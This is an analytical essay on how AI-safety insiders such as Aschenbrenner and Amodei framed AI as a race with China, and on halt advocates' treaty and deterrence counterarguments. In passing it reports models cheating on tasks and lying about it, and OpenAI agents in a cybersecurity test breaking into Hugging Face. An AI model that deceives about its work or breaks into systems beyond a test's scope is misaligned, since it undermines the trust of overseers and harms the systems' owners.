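# How safety-minded insiders at AI labs have framed AI as a race with China

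## The insiders, the race framing and the claim to be tested

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims nobody intended. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems. Since 2024, some people from that world have described AI development as a contest with China that the United States and its allies have to win. Others who share their fear of the technology want governments to stop its development by treaty and see talk of a race as an obstacle. Some of them also think that the people who were supposed to make AI safe have helped speed up its development.

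A frontier lab is a company whose models are among the most capable in existence; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. It is hard partly because an automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation.

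Export controls are the limits that the United States and its allies place on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The lead is the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated it at around six months, the time they thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States stopped alone.

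### Three insiders

A safety-affiliated insider is someone who works or worked at a frontier lab on safety, alignment or governance, or who leads a lab that presents safety as its purpose. Three such people wrote the most important texts here, and they disagree with one another.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. Rose-Hulman's lecture slides, *Situational Awareness* (2024), attribute the firing to an allegation that he leaked sensitive documents, while an Aalborg University course guide says it followed security concerns he had raised. Both accounts may be true. Two months after he was fired, he published a 165-page series of essays, also titled *Situational Awareness*. It treats the control of superhuman systems as an unsolved but solvable problem and argues for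 a national government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. He has since founded an investment fund.

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He started as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. He was later vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his host's introduction at a Council on Foreign Relations talk (The Singju Post, 2025). He is a safety-affiliated insider today mainly because of the company he leads. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that he and his co-founders meant Anthropic to show that a careful company could succeed, so that competitors would have to match its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but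 concedes that a safety-minded company at the front "also accelerates the field". He is also the best-known proponent of the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI and uses it to bargain.

Daniel Kokotajlo worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 until April 2024. Gizmodo quoted him as saying he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly". He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put about $2 million of equity at risk, though he ultimately kept it. The Decoder reported on a letter he co-signed to California's governor, in which the signatories wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its technology safe and left because they no longer trusted the company to do so.

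Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an American and a Chinese company racing to superhuman AI. By July 2026 his group had moved on to a plan that depends on a joint regulatory regime with China, according to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026). Kokotajlo fits the definition of an insider as well as anyone, but it is much less clear whether he promoted a race.

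### What counts as national-race framing

National-race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries, usually the United States and China, and demands that one's own side win or lead. Aschenbrenner does both in one sentence of his chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he writes that superintelligence "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Anthropic makes the demand more mildly in its paper on AI leadership in 2028: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, both include military power in the stakes. The essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes Amodei's phrase "robust military superiority" alongside Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage.

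The definition does not include speed. *Against Racing to AGI* critiques a narrower view, that it is in powerful nations' interest to speed up their own development to reach AGI first. A person can believe that democracies must lead and still want everyone, democracies included, to go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks the industry to slow down without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". An insider who uses the framing is therefore not necessarily asking anyone to speed up.

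It is also easy to mistake other writing about an AI race for this framing. A writer can report that a race exists without caring who wins it. Scher and colleagues describe the companies as already racing, "stuck in a collective action problem", and would like all of them to stop. Warning against a race is nearly the opposite of urging one side to win it, and Tegmark (2024) predicts in *The Hopium Wars* that if the United States fights China for AGI "the only winners will be machines". *AI 2027* is harder to classify. It discusses the race at length, but it has one ending in which the race continues and another in which it slows, and it disclaims any "recommendation or exhortation".

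Support for export controls doesn't settle the question either, because people support them for opposite reasons. Amodei wants to withhold chips from China during the years in which powerful AI may arrive, saying there is "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in that period (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Scher and colleagues also want controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, but theirs would apply to any country outside a treaty to halt powerful AI, and China would be a founding member of that treaty.

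"Race" often refers to American companies competing with each other. Karpf (2026) uses it this way in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* when he complains of "an outright race to win market share". Amodei's "race to the bottom" is also commercial, as is his Race to the Top, which he distinguishes from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### What halt advocates want

Halt advocates want an enforced international agreement to stop frontier AI development for many years or indefinitely. This goes further than a pause, which is temporary and could be undertaken by a single company or country. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence, have drafted such a treaty in full, with commentary on each article. They argue that because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence,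 nobody should build one until somebody does, which could take decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and sit on its executive council. Its main instrument is a cap on the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. The treaty would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The cap is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

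Inspectors would verify compliance by tracking chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, so inspectors could locate existing chips, follow new production and monitor how owners use them. Nobody would be allowed to hold more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities, an amount worth about $500,000 in 2025.

A cap on scale alone would not hold for long, because better algorithms produce the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues work with an estimate that the required number of operations falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. So the draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would undermine verification. The drafters admit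 that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

Countries that refuse to join would face export controls and sanctions, and as a last resort the coalition could disrupt their projects. Yudkowsky (2026), who belongs to the same organisation, says more bluntly in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that this means a conventional airstrike on a forbidden datacenter if diplomacy fails.

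The drafters accept that the United States would lose its lead. This conflicts with the national-race framing, because anyone convinced that the United States must win has a strong reason not to sign. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that being months behind could mean being behind for good, and each would be tempted to break out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues agree that a unilateral stop achieves little and that the parties would not trust one another, but they think verification could make a secret breakout hard enough to deter the parties from trying. Neither side can point to a comparable agreement on AI that has held or failed, and both cite nuclear arms control, which has examples that support each side.

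Halt advocates give several reasons for not leaving the problem to the labs' safety teams while diplomats talk. The technical one is that the labs were "not on track", as Scher and colleagues judged in late 2025. Despite developers' best efforts, users could still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheated on tasks and lied about it. Aligning a superintelligence should be far harder than fixing any of that. The labs mainly hope to have AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this "an irresponsible gamble", because a system capable of solving the problem may already be dangerous.

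Yudkowsky also argues that the industry selects for founders and investors who don't see the difficulty, since anyone who could be persuaded of it would not be running an AI company. If he is right, this explains a good deal, but the argument is almost impossible to test because any founder's optimism counts as confirmation.

OpenAI's history gives firmer support. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, left complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI then disbanded the team. This evidence covers only one company, and the estimate comes from one former employee. Leike went on to do alignment research at Anthropic, so he at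 least concluded that he had been at the wrong lab, not that safety work inside labs was pointless.

### The claim in four steps

All of this supports the view that safety work inside labs is not enough. The charge about rhetoric is stronger, namely that the work is harmful. Part of it comes from Tegmark, who observed that the entente strategy was gaining ground in national-security, AI safety and tech circles. Another part comes from the essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, which argues that the race narrative is "performative", meaning that it helps to produce the dangerous world it purports to describe.

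1. Insiders with safety credentials framed AI as a contest with China.
2. Their credentials made the framing more persuasive.
3. The framing changed decisions, by speeding development or by closing off a halt.
4. So safety work inside labs feeds the race.

Checking insiders' texts against the definition above can settle whether they used the framing. Scher and colleagues group Aschenbrenner and Amodei under the strategy of racing ahead while slowing opponents. Whether Kokotajlo used the framing is still an open question.

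Safety credentials helped the race argument only if officials would have listened less to the same argument from someone with no safety record. This is plausible, because a person known for fearing superintelligence sounds less like a salesman when urging a country to build it first. But Aschenbrenner also had inside knowledge of OpenAI, and Amodei speaks for one of the largest companies in the industry. If officials listened for those reasons, the two men's safety backgrounds made little difference.

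Evidence that the race framing sped up AI development would be easier to find than evidence that it prevented a halt, because faster development would show up in budgets, permits and government contracts, while a halt that never happened leaves almost no trace. *Against Aschenbrenner* suggests how the framing could prevent a halt, drawing on the scholar Nathan Sears's argument that twentieth-century efforts to remove threats to humanity as a whole failed when leaders came to see those threats as matters of national defence. By this account, the framing could rule out a treaty before anyone proposed one.

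Yudkowsky argues that stopping one executive or researcher changes nothing, because others take their place; if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the company would fire and replace him. This argument is a problem for his own side, because if advocates are as replaceable as researchers, somebody else would have made the case about China. A halt advocate can answer that although thousands of people can find the next improvement in an algorithm, a treaty depends on a handful of leaders, and who reaches them first may matter a great deal.

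The conclusion also needs a premise that is missing from the list. An essay on geopolitics is not safety work, even when its author used to do safety work, so a halt advocate has to show either that the safety work gave these writers their platform or that labs rely on the framing to recruit and keep safety researchers. Safety-minded companies can also feed a race just by building competitive models, and Amodei's remark about accelerating the field is consistent with this. Evidence that they had fed a race this way would count against the labs, but it would not show that talk of China had caused the harm.

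Some safety researchers do not frame AI as a race with China at all. Tegmark (2025), in *Which Side of the AI Safety Community Are You In?*, divided the field into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply that calls this division counterproductive, quotes "China" as one of several stock reasons Tegmark attributed to the first group, along with capitalism and a lack of regulation. A commenter under Tegmark's post complained that they fit neither camp, because they thought one should try for global coordination, prepare for worlds in which it fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Someone with those views could spend a career on safety at a frontier lab without arguing that America must win.

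## Aschenbrenner's case for a national AGI project

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that America must win the AI race. His case for a government-led AGI programme has five steps, and the conclusion depends on all of them. First, AI systems will take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Second, a country that has superintelligence will dominate every country that doesn't. Third, China can get there too, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Fourth, the United States can make the technology safe only if it is a year or two ahead, because a lead of a month or two leaves no time to slow down. Fifth, no startup can protect that lead or should control such a weapon, so the government will step in.

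### Automated research and military dominance

Aschenbrenner begins with the growth of AI training runs. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimated that the computing power used in the largest runs grows about threefold a year, and in *Lock Down the Labs*, that better algorithms add about as much again. Together, these make training runs effectively about ten times larger each year. On that basis, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his summary of the series. He expected that a lab with AGI could run millions of copies as AI researchers, which would make a decade of progress in a year. He called this the intelligence explosion and thought it would produce superintelligence by 2030.

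Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, doubted the timing early on and thought the assumptions behind it needed far more scrutiny. So far the forecast has done well. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Aschenbrenner also expected the systems of 2025 or 2026 to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the community behind Lean,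 a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct. People still lead most AI research, so the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner described has not happened, but its precondition, AI that can do AI research, is arriving roughly when he said it would.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that superintelligence would bring military dominance. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and was dug in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, but its weapons and sensors were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then give as large an advantage as the coalition had.

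Aschenbrenner believes the advantage would extend even to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch. Delaney is more doubtful in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, because dominating a nuclear power requires near-perfect success on the first attempt. A country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack by novel means might still leave it dozens of warheads to fire back.

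Katzke and Futerman (2024) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that the argument works only if progress near superintelligence is very abrupt. If military power instead grows gradually with AI, rivals can keep rough parity by developing and adopting the same technology, or can interfere long before anyone is dominant. Abrupt progress would have other consequences that could undermine Aschenbrenner's plan.

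### How China could catch up

In mid-2024 the best Chinese models were comparable to the second tier of American ones. Aschenbrenner thought this would change once the Communist Party took AGI seriously. Chinese firms could already make chips at 7 nanometres, which is behind the state of the art but good enough for AI. He estimated that Huawei's chip was only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar, and since chip fabrication is a small part of what a data centre costs, China could afford the difference. He expected electricity and construction to be the main limit, and over the previous decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

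The limit turned out to be chips, because China has abundant energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Aschenbrenner argued that China could also catch up through theft. A finished model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, even from far behind. The labs' algorithmic secrets are even easier to leak, because thousands of employees knew them and any one could explain the important ones in an hour's call. Aschenbrenner thought these secrets could soon be worth as much to the United States as a computing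 cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and he predicted that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

That deadline passed in June 2026, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national programme, judges that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. Chinese labs remain only months behind with much less hardware. Spying would explain that, but so would good engineers, published research and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also forecast that secrecy would open a wide gap between the leading labs' private models and the ones anybody can download. That forecast has failed, and the best downloadable models are now Chinese. *A Two-Year Scorecard*, a partly AI-written assessment from mid-2026, calls the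 forecast his clearest miss.

### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win partly so that it would have time to slow down. He expected the period of automated research to raise safety problems that nobody could solve in a hurry. A developer might need to stop for six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of its computers from making models stronger to making them trustworthy. A country two years ahead could "cash in" parts of its lead this way, but if the lead were only two months, each side would fear that the other would reach superintelligence during the delay, and both would press on with systems they didn't understand.

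The same reasoning leads him to accept slower research for the sake of secrecy. If strict security slows American labs by a tenth, the country keeps nine-tenths of its progress as a national advantage, whereas theft would leave it with no advantage.

Aschenbrenner bases his doubts about a safety treaty on a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the superpowers cut their arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to build a few in secret could threaten everyone else. He thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way, since a few months of secret work might be decisive. He would therefore negotiate only once it was clear that the United States would win, when China would have no better option than a deal. China would accept non-proliferation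 and safety rules in return for a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

The plan needs a longer lead than the United States has. Scher and colleagues put the lead at around six months in 2025, and the best Chinese models were still only months behind at the end of 2026. A single six-month delay of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would use up the whole lead. By his own reasoning, the country is closer to the dangerous case than to the safe one, and it would have to lengthen its lead severalfold before it had much time to spare.

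### The programme he foresees

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why no company could manage superintelligence alone, including the risk of espionage. A security expert told him that even after a crash effort, a private lab would probably lose its model if China made stealing it a top priority. Proper protection would mean data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in sealed government facilities, submit to vetting and constant monitoring, and give up some of their freedom to leave. He doubts that anyone but the government could impose these measures.

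He also objects to private control of such a weapon. He warns that a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and notes that the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed when first tested. He is presumably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. He doesn't trust the labs on safety either, because they are startups with commercial incentives and none can easily slow down while its competitors continue. He thinks regulation would be too slow, since the decisions would come weekly and on ambiguous evidence.

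Aschenbrenner imagines the programme as a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, which would work together much as Boeing and the Defense Department do. It would not have to be a literal nationalisation. The labs would agree to merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would supply trillions of dollars. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected Washington to be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, and the programme to be running by 2027 or 2028.

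Aschenbrenner proposes that close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO democracies, develop superintelligence together, as Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb under the wartime Quebec Agreement. Other countries, including dictatorships, would be offered something like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would share peaceful applications and promise not to use superintelligence against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. Once the most dangerous period was over, private companies would develop civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its bomber technology in the 707 airliner.

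Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". Readers have taken it as both. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* says he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says he calls for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Dubach overstates it, but the chapter contains plenty of advice. Aschenbrenner predicts the government takeover, the merger of the labs and the dates. He recommends that the takeover happen early, that the labs tighten security at once, that companies build their clusters in the United States rather than in dictatorships, that the Senate confirm the programme's leaders, and that Washington make the offer to other countries. He leaves open whether the programme would be any good, yet he calls it the only sane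 option available. The prediction also strengthens the recommendation, because a reader who already expects a government project will argue about how to run it rather than whether to have one.

Katzke and Futerman object that such a programme would endanger the democracy it was meant to defend. They argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as the country had over its enemies, and that a race would make them build it quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the American military could already seize power, but that old institutions and habits prevent it, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. But when he writes about China, he warns that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would no longer need to fear a coup. The generals' refusal would also be a weaker safeguard in America if the president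 had such an army, because the president would not need their cooperation.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes remedies including whistleblower protection, formal channels for dissent, and emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders could trigger. Such rules would have to be established before the programme succeeded, because afterwards its leaders might be able to ignore them.

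### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about money and hardware have been good, though his investment forecast was probably too low. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. In November 2026 Xinhua reported that Nvidia's revenue for a single quarter was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. At that rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would be roughly $430 billion a year. Aschenbrenner's rule of thumb is that chips make up a little over half the cost of a data centre, which would put total investment somewhere around $800 billion. He expected $1 trillion a year by 2027. A Carnegie Endowment paper on data centres cites an April 2026 CNBC report that big technology companies' capital spending alone would exceed that figure in 2027.

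Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of 2026 to match about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips and to draw about one gigawatt. The largest sites draw roughly 900 megawatts and have about the computing power he predicted. He was too optimistic about revenue. He thought a big technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026, but in March the best-placed company was at about $60 billion.

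The political forecasts are harder to grade because the programme isn't due until 2027 or 2028. He thought a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, would help convince officials, and one has arguably occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluation group METR described in August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not merged and are still competing. President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force in October, but according to Bloomberg he told foreign leaders in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

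None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's forecast. He compared the shift he expected to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. If the shift is that sudden, little would happen beforehand, which also makes his forecast hard to disprove before 2028.

### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that if China believed an American programme would destroy its ability to deter an attack, it might see stopping the work early as safer than letting it finish. It could use cyberattacks or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war limited.

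The United States could avoid this danger only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the programme had got, or thought it could still win. But if China doesn't understand the stakes, the United States has nobody to race. A project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. And if China thinks it can win, the race must be close, which leaves no safety margin. Espionage creates a similar problem, because China will keep up if it can steal the results and will have more reason to attack if it can't.

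This weakens Aschenbrenner's plan most at the point where he would offer China a deal. He would wait until an American victory was certain, when China would have the strongest motive to strike. He recognises the problem and hopes the offer would head off "last-ditch military attempts". He also points out that some analysts expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the year he gives for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues more directly that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war.

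Abrupt progress also makes accidents more likely. An AI system can surpass every army only if its abilities grow extremely fast, which leaves developers little time to check that their methods of control still work. Losing control of such a system would be about as bad as an accident can be.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back provided that the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table has the 2 and the 0 swapped, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*,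 holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With numbers like these, a treaty would need only modest verification.

The result depends heavily on what a state gets by racing alone. If that payoff is *T* instead of 2, the required probability becomes 1/(11 − *T*). When *T* is 9, a state must think its rival is at least 50% likely to hold back. When *T* is 10, it must be certain, and above 10 no amount of trust is enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think *T* is low, because a state racing alone still risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner thinks *T* is high, because a country with a long lead could manage those dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest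 could lead countries to a moratorium, but the value of winning has to be assumed in any such model.

The example that helps Aschenbrenner most comes from Katzke and Futerman. If the American government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers both outcomes equally bad, it should build. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show why a state might accept a risk to all of humanity, and they answer that both states would still prefer a world in which neither builds. The best reply is that this does not explain how either government could get there. Until inspections can bring the 20% risk below 10%, a country that holds back takes the greater risk.

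The dispute is largely about verification. Katzke and Futerman think it is feasible because a superintelligence programme would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. They concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make detection harder. Algorithms have improved a lot since then. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in AI capability, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This weakens the case for relying on a treaty now, but it doesn't show that the United States could build a two-year lead without provoking an attack.

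### Whether a rival would sabotage it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would not let such a bid for dominance succeed. They expect a state that sees a rival close to superintelligence to sabotage the project, starting with covert interference and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished.

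They want governments to make this stand-off more stable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states should tell each other what would provoke sabotage, above all fully automated AI research, and should escalate in steps. States should also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways a rival would see as a threat, and develop ways to verify one another's compliance.

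That last piece of advice conflicts with the security lockdown that Aschenbrenner considers most urgent. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a stand-off is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. *Against Racing to AGI* warns that if frontier projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. The lockdown would therefore leave China with only violent ways to stop an American project.

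MAIM itself has critics, and some of their points help Aschenbrenner's case. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its programme loses as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. David Abecassis of MIRI thought that automated research might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to react. Peter Wildeford, who criticises MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, joined Delaney in doubting that either country could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, since they are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make the riskiest methods more expensive, that most projections give automated research months or years to reach superintelligence, and that automated research could turn a small lead into a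 large one. This last reply supports Aschenbrenner's premise about dominance but undermines his confidence that the programme would get that far.

The best defence of Aschenbrenner's project is that China may well not carry out its threat of sabotage. Attacking American soil would risk nuclear war, and China may prefer to follow closely or steal the results. Delaney's personal estimate is a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he puts the chance of sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60%. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that sabotage would stop the programme.

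The same numbers look worse for Aschenbrenner's case if one stops at the second part. They imply a 42% chance of attacks that set the United States back six months or more, and six months is roughly its entire present lead. They also imply a 17% chance that the United States suffers such attacks and refuses to give in, which is the most likely path to a major war. These are one analyst's guesses, but Aschenbrenner, who wants a programme that would "fend off all-out attacks", gives no estimate of the risk himself.

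## Amodei's entente: a coalition of democracies that stays ahead

Dario Amodei published his own case for staying ahead of China in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's. It takes up a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), a long essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. Amodei wanted private AI companies to work closely with democratic governments, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge.

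Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

### The stick and the carrot

Amodei thinks AI will tend to improve health whoever builds it, but he sees no similar tendency for it to advance democracy. Both sides of a conflict can use AI, and better surveillance and propaganda help dictators. He also recalls that twenty years ago American policymakers expected trade to make China more liberal, which didn't happen. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to protect themselves and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian states.

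The entente strategy is his "current guess" at how to get it. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, while offering a share in the benefits of powerful AI to countries that support it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme in which the United States gave countries civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to stop competing and accept the benefits than to fight a stronger enemy.

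Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had won for good looked most plausible. The lead might be temporary at first, but he thinks the coalition may be able to make it last.

Amodei doesn't discuss how his offer to China conflicts with his hope that AI will loosen authoritarian rule from within. Under his plan, democracies would provide information channels that dictators can't block, and every dissident could carry an AI as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped to topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. China's leaders would be accepting benefits from a coalition that was helping their citizens to remove them. Aschenbrenner's version of the deal included a guarantee of non-interference, but Amodei's doesn't, so the Communist Party would have little reason to accept it unless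 it had already lost.

An entente is an understanding between states that falls short of a formal alliance, like the one between Britain and France in 1904. Amodei says in a footnote that the term is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the same strategy. No paper with that title seems to have appeared since, so his few paragraphs are still the main public statement of the idea. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* takes a very different view. It criticises national-security circles for imagining a sprint to AGI that somebody will win within a few years, and recommends preparing for a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies and institutions. If that is right, a short lead in the best models is worth much less than Amodei thinks.

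### DeepSeek and the chip controls

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a fraction of the cost. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in a post, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), that the controls had become more important.

Amodei argued that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling by about four times a year for everybody. DeepSeek had roughly kept to that trend, matching American models that were seven to ten months old. Companies put the savings into training smarter models, because those models are worth so much. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. A company can smuggle thousands of chips, but smuggling millions is much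 harder.

The controls would therefore help determine how many countries had such systems. If China got the chips, both it and the United States would have the systems, and Amodei feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have the systems for a while. He thought this lead might last, because AI systems would help build better ones. He said he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

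The claim about millions of chips looks weaker now. If Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations, as Jared Kaplan wrote in December, the final training runs were fairly small. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 of them would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days. DeepSeek reportedly had around 50,000 chips of that generation when Amodei wrote his post, though many were weaker versions made for export. Labs also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so export controls still slow Chinese companies down, but they may not stop a Chinese lab from training one very strong model.

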